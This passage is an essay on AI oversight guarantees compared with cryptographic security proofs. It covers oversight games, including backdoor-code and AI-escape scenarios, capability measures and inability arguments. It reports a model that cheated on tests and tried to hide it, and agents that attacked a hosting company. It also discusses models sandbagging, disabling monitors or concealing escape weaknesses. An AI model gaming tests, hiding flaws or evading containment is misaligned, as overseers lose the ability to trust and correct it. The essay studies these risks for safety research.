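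Engels and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the formula for the Guard's chance of winning is:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the Guard and Houdini have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard's chance falls to about 9%. The researchers then compared each model's two game ratings with its general capability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

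They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, rise with general capability, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. They checked this on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and always moves to 6, 11, 16 and 21 cannot lose. Once a model finds this strategy, more capability doesn't help it or its opponent. An overseer with a strategy like that would have a guarantee independent of capability, but the games that resemble real oversight had no strategy that simple.

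| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story that another model narrates | 9.4% |

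The gap is in general capability, and the percentages come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the game results. The figure for debate is the highest, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

How each side improves may be more informative. In debate, more capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions, but they were not better at persuading the judge, because each debater faced an equally capable opponent. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gained more from capability than the Guard because stronger models more often wrote a working backdoor, though their working backdoors were no harder to notice. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from capability than the Houdini does.

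They also calculated when it is worthwhile to oversee a strong system through a chain of intermediate ones. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general capability, and both improve at the same rate. People trust one Guard and want to oversee a system 500 points more capable. After each successful step, the overseen system becomes the next trusted Guard.

| Steps | Houdini's advantage at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
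|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds a chance of failure. Two steps are best here, and the process still fails more than 80% of the time. If the Guard's initial advantage were 800 points instead of 200, three steps would be best and would succeed about 93% of the time. The estimates in the table of games assume the best number of steps.

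For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American safety standards that allow fewer than 10⁻⁵ aircraft fatalities per hour and fewer than 10⁻⁴ reactor core accidents per year. They also give a formula for how long control would last if developers had to repeat the process. If each attempt fails with probability p and attempts are τ apart, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is:

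τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With a 5% chance of failure and a new generation every four months, that is about four and a half years.

These games are weak evidence about real oversight. Engels and colleagues told models to act as adversaries, and a model with its own hidden aim may behave differently. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people, and pretending to escape in a story is much easier than escaping. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and extends straight-line fits beyond the models tested. The method could still give developers a measured curve for e(k) in a realistic setting, which they lack.

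### More resources and longer keys

UK AISI's asymptotic guarantees also depend on factors that a developer can increase, such as the quality of human data, training time and network capacity. These factors resemble a key length but differ from it in several ways.

Adding ten bits to a key makes a brute-force search about a thousand times longer. By contrast, in standard learning theory, the number of training examples needed for an error rate ε grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, so a thousandfold reduction in errors takes at least a thousand times as much data.

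Some of these resources also make the possible adversary stronger. A longer training run or a larger network may bring the system closer to the behaviour the proof describes, but it also makes the system more capable, whereas a longer key doesn't make an eavesdropper's computer faster. A developer would therefore need to show that the error shrinks faster than the danger grows, which the asymptotic proof alone doesn't show.

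Human data quality has a different limit, because a developer can hire better judges only until it has the best ones. The guarantee also doesn't put a number on "enough", which was Bellare's complaint about asymptotic cryptography. Experiments could help to estimate that number. In one that AISI describes, called sandwiching, researchers check whether people working with a model can match someone with more expertise. AISI warns that tasks easy enough to check this way may be unusually easy to align, and that it is still far from being able to support a safety case with an asymptotic guarantee.

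In a 2019 online discussion about whether AI safety requires proofs, one participant said that engineers in other fields get most of their confidence from tests, such as crash tests for cars. Another replied that engineers first understand why a design should work and use tests mainly to catch mistakes. Engineers also leave a safety margin, for example by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be. The second participant argued that AI developers cannot do this because nobody knows which number to double to make a system safer.

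The remark is still right about a model's goals, but some safeguards do have a parameter that can be doubled to strengthen them. In the debate protocol by Li and colleagues, about 190 debates over three rounds catch a lie with 95% probability, and twice as many would catch it with more than 99.7%. Running more debates protects only against false answers to suitable questions. No known parameter can be increased in the same way to make a model less likely to act on a hidden aim.

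### What could k be?

A developer needs to measure k for every form of guarantee except the one that is independent of capability. Cryptographers can choose a bound far above what anyone could compute, instead of measuring their adversaries, because long keys require little extra computation. Alignment safeguards offer no such margin, so an error in measuring k could make a guarantee false.

The best-known measure is the time horizon that METR, a Berkeley organization that evaluates AI models, calculates from software tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. METR put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks,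 so the results gave little evidence of the limit of its ability.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test setup, obtained answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to conceal what it had done. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored, and considered neither figure reliable. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, which is roughly a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. A guarantee that applied only up to a time horizon of 100 hours would cover the model under one scoring method but not the other.

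METR also considered measurements above 16 hours unstable, because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. In its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new set of tasks includes much longer ones. On these, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. They still do worse than people when a task calls for judgement instead of an answer that someone can check.

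Some critics think the horizons are too long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real work. If he is right, a developer who uses k to decide that a system has reached a ceiling will stop too early, which is harmless. But in a guarantee based on a bounded gap, overestimating the overseer is dangerous, because the real gap would be larger than the developer thinks.

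METR has also proposed a measure in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the AI system is cheaper, and above it the person is. METR tested this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Its estimates of the horizon for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Money is closer than task length to the number of steps that cryptographers count, but these figures come from a single project and METR regards the human cost as very uncertain.

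In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a much simpler measure, perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts the next token in data it hasn't seen, and lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of this score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a recent model began to produce what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics.

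Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor models better. This is a ceiling guarantee in outline, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge between perplexities of about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. A developer therefore couldn't tell from a model's perplexity whether the model could cause a particular harm.

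Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements after the initial training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly increased what models can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity. By METR's measure, GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes and GPT-5.2 tasks of about 6 hours, a 90-fold difference. A guarantee extended from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 because of their similar perplexity would have ignored nearly all of that gain.

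Comparing companies is harder still. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider different laboratories' scores directly comparable. Developers train on different data and test on different text. Perplexity also has an unknown floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki expects small gains near that floor to bring larger gains in ability. If so, equal changes in perplexity would not correspond to equal changes in k.

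No single measure of capability is likely to suit every harm. For a guarantee against cyberattacks, a direct test of hacking ability would be more useful than a general score, but the ability to deceive has no equally clear test. A deceptive model might also score low on purpose.

### Inability arguments and safety cases

Developers already use capability ceilings in what safety researchers call inability arguments. A developer specifies a harm, identifies an ability that the harm requires, and tests whether the model has that ability. If it doesn't, the model cannot cause the harm, whatever its goals. The argument doesn't depend on the model being aligned, but it holds only if the tests showed the model's full ability.

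OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) turns such arguments into rules. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. Below High, the developer relies largely on the model's inability. A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, could make any inability argument false without anyone noticing, yet the framework lists sandbagging as an area that still needs research.

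METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was visible, because this suggested that people would notice more serious problems too. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result is therefore harder to interpret when a model is capable enough to have faked it.

An inability argument can form part of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case relative to a particular context of use. For example, a case for a chatbot doesn't cover the same model with access to a company's servers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, both when they build them and when they release them.

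OpenAI published initial guidelines for the first of these points in September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

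That admission bears directly on e(k). An aircraft engineer can estimate a new design's failure rate partly from years of experience with similar designs. But if each level of capability brings behaviour that the previous one lacked, the failure rate at one level is little evidence of the rate at the next.

OpenAI's guidelines for safer training combine alignment training, containment and monitoring rather than relying on models being unable to cause harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They apply only to reinforcement learning. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognize tests, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, with any of them able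 to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

That report recommends that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, and undo its effects. In the inductive form, this would let them repair a broken chain, but only if they discovered which generation had gone wrong.

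In the template, these practices mostly describe T(k). Bounding e(k) would require evidence about how often each practice fails at a given capability and whether they fail together. A model that could break out of its sandbox might also be able to disable the monitor, so multiplying the two failure rates could greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape. If they fail, that is evidence that the containment holds against models up to about their level of capability, and the company can repeat the test with each stronger model. But this assumes that the models try their best. A misaligned model could find a weakness and not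 report it, so that it could escape later.

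## How far should a proof of alignment be trusted?

A developer with a proved alignment guarantee would still have to judge how likely it was to hold in practice. Cryptographers have faced that question since the 1970s, and some schemes they trusted turned out to be insecure, including several with proofs. The fault can lie in the definition of security (which includes the threat model), the proof, the hardness assumption or the implementation.

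### Where broken schemes went wrong

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption schemes. It uses the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. In general this is one of the hardest problems in NP, but it is easy if each number is larger than the sum of all those before it, as in 2, 3, 7, 14. You can make 23 by taking the largest number that fits at each step, which gives 14, then 7, then 2.

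The receiver keeps such a list secret and publishes a disguised version. To make it, the receiver multiplies each number by a secret multiplier and takes the remainder after dividing by another secret number. With a multiplier of 12 and a divisor of 31, the published list is 24, 5, 22, 13. A sender encrypts the bits 1011 by adding the first, third and fourth numbers, which gives 59. The receiver multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and divides by 31 to get a remainder of 23. The receiver then uses the secret list to recover the bits from 23.

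Merkle and Hellman assumed, without a reduction to support it, that disguised lists were about as hard as arbitrary ones. In 1982 Adi Shamir found an efficient way to recover a pair of numbers that turns the published list back into an easy one. In 1984 Ernest Brickell broke a version that repeated the disguise several times.

Goldwasser and Micali's proof was sound, but their definition of security considered only adversaries who never get anything decrypted. A real server decrypts whatever people send it, and its reaction may reveal the result. In their scheme, multiplying a ciphertext by the public number y flips the encrypted bit. With n = 15 and y = 2, an adversary who wants to read the ciphertext 4 can submit 8, learn that it decrypts to 1, and conclude that the original bit was 0.

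Moni Naor and Moti Yung addressed part of this problem in 1990 with a definition that lets the adversary request decryptions until it receives the ciphertext it wants to read. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the adversary keep requesting decryptions after that, for any ciphertext except the one it wants to read. Designers of practical systems mostly ignored this stronger definition until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked the use of RSA in SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic. RSA lets anyone turn an encrypted message into the encryption of a chosen multiple of it. Bleichenbacher sent such multiples to a server, which rejected those that were badly formatted. Each one the server accepted narrowed the range of possible messages, and about a million attempts were enough to recover the original.

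Many cryptographers believed that OAEP, a way of padding messages before RSA encryption, met the stronger definition. Bellare and Rogaway had published it in 1994 with a proof that treated its hash functions as perfectly random. The argument was that nobody could make a valid ciphertext without computing certain hash values, and anyone who had computed them would already know the message. A decryption would therefore tell an adversary nothing new.

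In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the security proof for OAEP, a padding scheme used with RSA. The proof had not accounted for an adversary who might be able to alter someone else's ciphertext into another valid one by relying on hash values that the original sender computed. Shoup also proved that no standard reduction could close the gap for every function of RSA's general kind. Within months, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues proved OAEP secure for RSA in particular, though with a looser reduction.

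SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, had a different problem. Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used library of cryptographic software, described a weakness in its encryption in 2002. That year Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proposed repairs and proved them secure. But in 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson published an attack that those proofs didn't cover. SSH sends data in packets that begin with an encrypted length, and the attack works as follows:

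1. The attacker copies one block of an intercepted ciphertext and sends it as the start of a new packet.
2. The receiver decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as the packet's length.
3. The attacker sends more data a little at a time until the receiver has a full packet, finds that its authentication tag is wrong and closes the connection.
4. The amount of data sent reveals the length, and from it the attacker can work out 32 bits of the original message.

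OpenSSH, the most popular version, closed the connection if the length was implausible, so the attack recovered those 32 bits only about once in 262,000 attempts. The earlier proofs had assumed that every ciphertext arrives whole, so the attack was impossible in their model. In 2010, Paterson and Watson published a proof for a different mode of encryption, using a model in which data can arrive in pieces.

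SIKE was a candidate for an encryption standard that would resist quantum computers. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves, even for someone who knew where the map sent certain extra points. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those points and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret. The smallest version took about an hour on a single processor core and the largest took less than a day, so longer keys added little protection. The general problem, without the extra points, is still unbroken.

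| Scheme | Proposed or proved secure | Broken or corrected | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman | 1978 | 1982 | Assumption |
| RSA as used in SSL | 1993, without a proof | 1998 | Definition, because designers ignored decryption requests |
| OAEP | 1994 | 2001 | Proof |
| SSH | 2002 | 2009 | Definition, because the model left out partial packets |
| SIKE | 2011 | 2022 | Assumption |

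Implementations fail too. In 2001 James Manger showed that if a program using OAEP reports two kinds of decryption error differently, about 1,100 queries can recover a message encrypted with a 1,024-bit key.

Other proofs have also had mistakes. OCB2, a method of encrypting and authenticating data, became an international standard in 2009. About 15 years after OCB2 was proposed, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* described practical attacks on it. They were possible because one of its components is secure only under technical restrictions that OCB2 doesn't always meet. In 2012 Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu found an error in the proof for GCM, a method that protects much of the internet's traffic. GCM remains in use with a corrected proof that guarantees less.

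A sound scheme can fail when people use it for a purpose its definition doesn't cover. Facebook used GCM to let users report abusive attachments in encrypted chats. Reporting is reliable only if no ciphertext can decrypt to two different files under two different keys. The usual definition of security doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes that the people who hold the keys are honest. *Fast Message Franking*, by Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, describes an attack that broke the reporting system. *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks*, by Menda, Len and colleagues, later reported similar weaknesses in three other well-known encryption methods.

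### Are security proofs worth having?

Koblitz and Menezes have criticized provable security in a series of papers since 2004. They argue that the name is misleadingly strong, that many proofs support weak conclusions, and that few people check long proofs carefully. It took seven years for anyone to find the gap in OAEP's proof, which is good evidence for the last point.

They also worry that designers will trust a proof enough to remove protections. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on a secret key. An earlier protocol checked that public keys were valid, but Krawczyk dropped the check because his proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes found a mistake in the proof and attacks that the check would have stopped.

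Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs encourage precision and rule out some kinds of attack, which lets testers concentrate on the others. An obstacle in a proof can also point to a real weakness.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in 2006 that their criticism rested on philosophical errors and misconceptions about theoretical research. Damgård defended reductions, even loose ones, on more practical grounds, and the five cases support his argument. The OAEP and SSH proofs were faulty or incomplete, but both led to corrected proofs. Merkle–Hellman and SIKE were broken because each relied on an assumption made for that particular scheme. An assumption that a model has good goals is even more specific to one system.

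The mailing-list post *New "latticeproofs" survey paper* suggests reviewing a scheme with a security proof by asking whether the underlying problem is hard enough, whether there are attacks outside the proof's model, and whether the proof is correct. It adds that how much work a full review takes helps predict whether reviewers missed a devastating attack.

Doubts about any of these points limit the assurance a theorem can give. Suppose a theorem bounds the probability of some harm at one in a million, but reviewers think there is a 3% chance that one of its assumptions is false. They can conclude only that the probability of harm is below about 3%. Tightening the bound to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

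### Dai's pessimism and Christiano's reply

Christiano compared his search for a training method with no plausible failure story to early cryptography. In the comments, Dai asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano "a lot more pessimistic", as it had Dai. He also asked whether Christiano would want alignment proofs before letting a system become superintelligent, and what Christiano would do if nobody could be confident in the definitions, assumptions and proofs.

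Another comment on LessWrong gives reasons for this pessimism. Cryptographers needed decades to turn "security" into precise definitions, even though they could prove theorems and test their algorithms. Concepts in alignment are harder to define, and experiments are harder to run. Researchers might therefore end up with ideas that are only roughly right, which could do harm by making developers feel safe.

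Christiano answered that he wasn't sure. Concrete cases of careful analyses being wrong in subtle and surprising ways might make him more pessimistic. But in his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a security model leaves out, and the attacks succeed because people don't make security a priority. He thought that a layperson with his theoretical background could quickly find such an attack on almost any system with a security proof.

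He suggested SSH as a test. Either its proof had no important weakness, people already knew of one, an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort, or only an expert could find one, with a lot of effort. He guessed that people already knew of one, and that if they didn't, a layperson could find one.

Chosen-ciphertext attacks support Christiano's argument, since theorists had defined the danger seven years before Bleichenbacher exploited it. The SSH attack is a less clear case. The receiver acts on part of a packet before checking it, a weakness that is simple to describe, yet the attack came seven years after the proofs. OAEP is the kind of case he asked for, because experts had the right definition in mind and still missed an error in a short proof. His argument also gives developers limited comfort, because a gap known to theorists can do as much damage as an unknown one if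 nobody fixes it. SSL remained vulnerable for years after the stronger definition appeared.

Christiano also answered that alignment may be a different kind of problem. Cryptographers face an adversary whatever they design, whereas alignment is more about not creating one. He said it wasn't clear whether the two problems behave alike. If training never produces a system that looks for gaps, a proof with gaps may be good enough, because only an accident would expose them. But the developer needs a separate argument that training won't produce such a system. If that argument fails, the developer faces an adversary that will search for every other gap.

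He didn't want to rely on proofs alone. Before using an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic, he would also want demonstrations of what happens when key claims are false, tests on hostile inputs, and training runs made as bad as possible without violating the alignment argument.

### AI systems that find the gaps

Cryptographers trust a hardness assumption largely because capable people have failed to refute it. In 2026, AI systems found weaknesses that those people had missed.

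The most important case is HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Luo and colleagues broke its original hardness assumption in 2024 by finding a symmetry of the lattice, and HAWK's designers then amended the assumption (van Gent and Pulles, 2025, *HAWK*). van Gent and Pulles proved that knowing a suitable symmetry of the lattice behind a key would halve the number of security bits, but they had no way to find one. In May 2026 the American standards agency NIST advanced HAWK to a third round of review, where it was the only lattice-based scheme among nine candidates, according to The Hacker News (2026). NIST warned that HAWK's security assumptions were "relatively novel" (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

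By the end of June, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the missing symmetry, and the company published the attack on 28 July. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. The resulting attack greatly reduces the estimated work needed to recover a secret key:

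| Version | Earlier estimate | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a weakened version for researchers to attack | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. The attack is still far from practical against the other two versions. Their exponents fell by 28% and 37%, less than the halving of key strength that Anthropic describes. Unlike the attack on SIKE, this one still takes exponential time, so longer keys would restore the security margin, but they would also remove much of HAWK's efficiency advantage.

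HAWK had other weaknesses. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted a claim in its specification about attackers who choose the public keys they register. The claim fails because the official verifier hardly checks such keys. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described a method that would recover keys in polynomial time if four unproved number-theoretic heuristics are true. Longer keys would give little protection against it.

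Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, gave five models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack. Most came from past NIST competitions, and people had already broken some of the 191. Of the 142 with no known attack fast enough to run as a test, the models broke 14 at full strength. Ten of those breaks exploited errors in the reference code, two exploited gaps in the specification, and two exploited flaws in the design.

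One design flaw was in SpoC, a method of encrypting and authenticating data on small devices. One version of SpoC skips a scrambling step when the message and its attached data are both empty. Two models independently found that an attacker could exploit this to recover the whole key with two queries.

The other was in KINDI, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Such schemes usually re-encrypt each decrypted message and compare the result with the received ciphertext, which stops attackers from learning anything from altered ciphertexts. KINDI's designers skipped this step to save time because they had a lemma that only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given key. The lemma is false, and Claude Mythos 5 recovered the secret key by sending slightly altered ciphertexts. As with HMQV, the designers had removed a protection because they relied on a faulty proof.

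Still, none of the models carried out the published attack on SIKE in the time allowed. Fluri and colleagues found that failures usually occurred when the models tried to turn a correct idea into working code.

Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attack works only on a version with seven of the ten scrambling rounds, and it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses. Early runs ended with a report that there was nothing easy to find, and the model made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas. An unsuccessful search by an AI is therefore weak evidence that no attack exists.

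Anthropic says that none of its results affects systems in use, but they weaken one common reason for trusting an assumption, which is that experts have failed to refute it. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. If an assumption about AI training rests on the same kind of evidence, a system more capable than the human experts may find what they missed. That system might be the one the guarantee covers, and it would have no reason to publish what it found.

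### What a proof checker can and cannot catch

A computer that checks every step of a proof would have rejected the proof of KINDI's lemma and exposed the gap in the OAEP proof. In 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of the corrected OAEP theorem. Machine checking is an improvement, especially when AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them. Mythos found its attack on AES in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

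A proof checker would not have helped with SSH, because the theorem was about a receiver that handles only whole packets. It would also have accepted a valid proof that SIKE is secure if its assumption holds. Checking code against a specification can catch errors like those in ten of the benchmark's schemes, but the specification may leave out something important, as it did for the two schemes with gaps.

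Green makes the same point about proofs in Lean, which depend heavily on the wording of the theorem and often need a human expert to check that wording. A formal statement can even be trivially true. One researcher wanted to prove that his operating system leaked no information, but a colleague showed him that his formula was true of every function.

An attack on a cipher can be tested by running it against fresh keys, but nobody has a similar test for whether a formal definition of deception matches what people mean by the word. One forum commenter thinks formulating the right theorem about AI safety will probably be harder than proving it.

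### Proofs as evidence of understanding

In the 2019 discussion about whether AI safety requires proofs, the participant who defended them argued that people who understand a system well enough to predict that it is safe can usually prove it, so the lack of a proof suggests that they don't understand it. A programmer who knows why a sorting method works, for example, has already found most of the proof that its output is always in order. The participant expected safety to come mostly from this understanding rather than from the proofs themselves, so a safe AI would pass a check for deception because of how its designers had built it.

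The other participant doubted that concepts such as deception can be defined precisely enough for a proof. Clear cases may be easy to recognize in tests even if borderline cases have no right answer, so testing could be much easier than proof. This is plausible for a system that isn't trying to pass the tests, but less convincing for a capable system that knows what the testers count as a clear case.

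If an AI produces a million-line proof and a proof checker accepts it, the theorem follows from its assumptions, but perhaps nobody understands why. The proof is then little evidence that the designers understand their system or chose the right theorem. A shorter argument that people can follow might be better evidence of both, even if it is less rigorous.

A proof also isn't always necessary. In another forum discussion, a commenter said they would be comfortable switching on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture was true, meaning that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Someone replied that a theorem of the form "if X is true, the system is safe" is most useful when people are much more confident in X than they were in the system's safety. Nobody has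 tested any assumption about how training shapes a model's goals nearly as thoroughly as Goldbach's conjecture.
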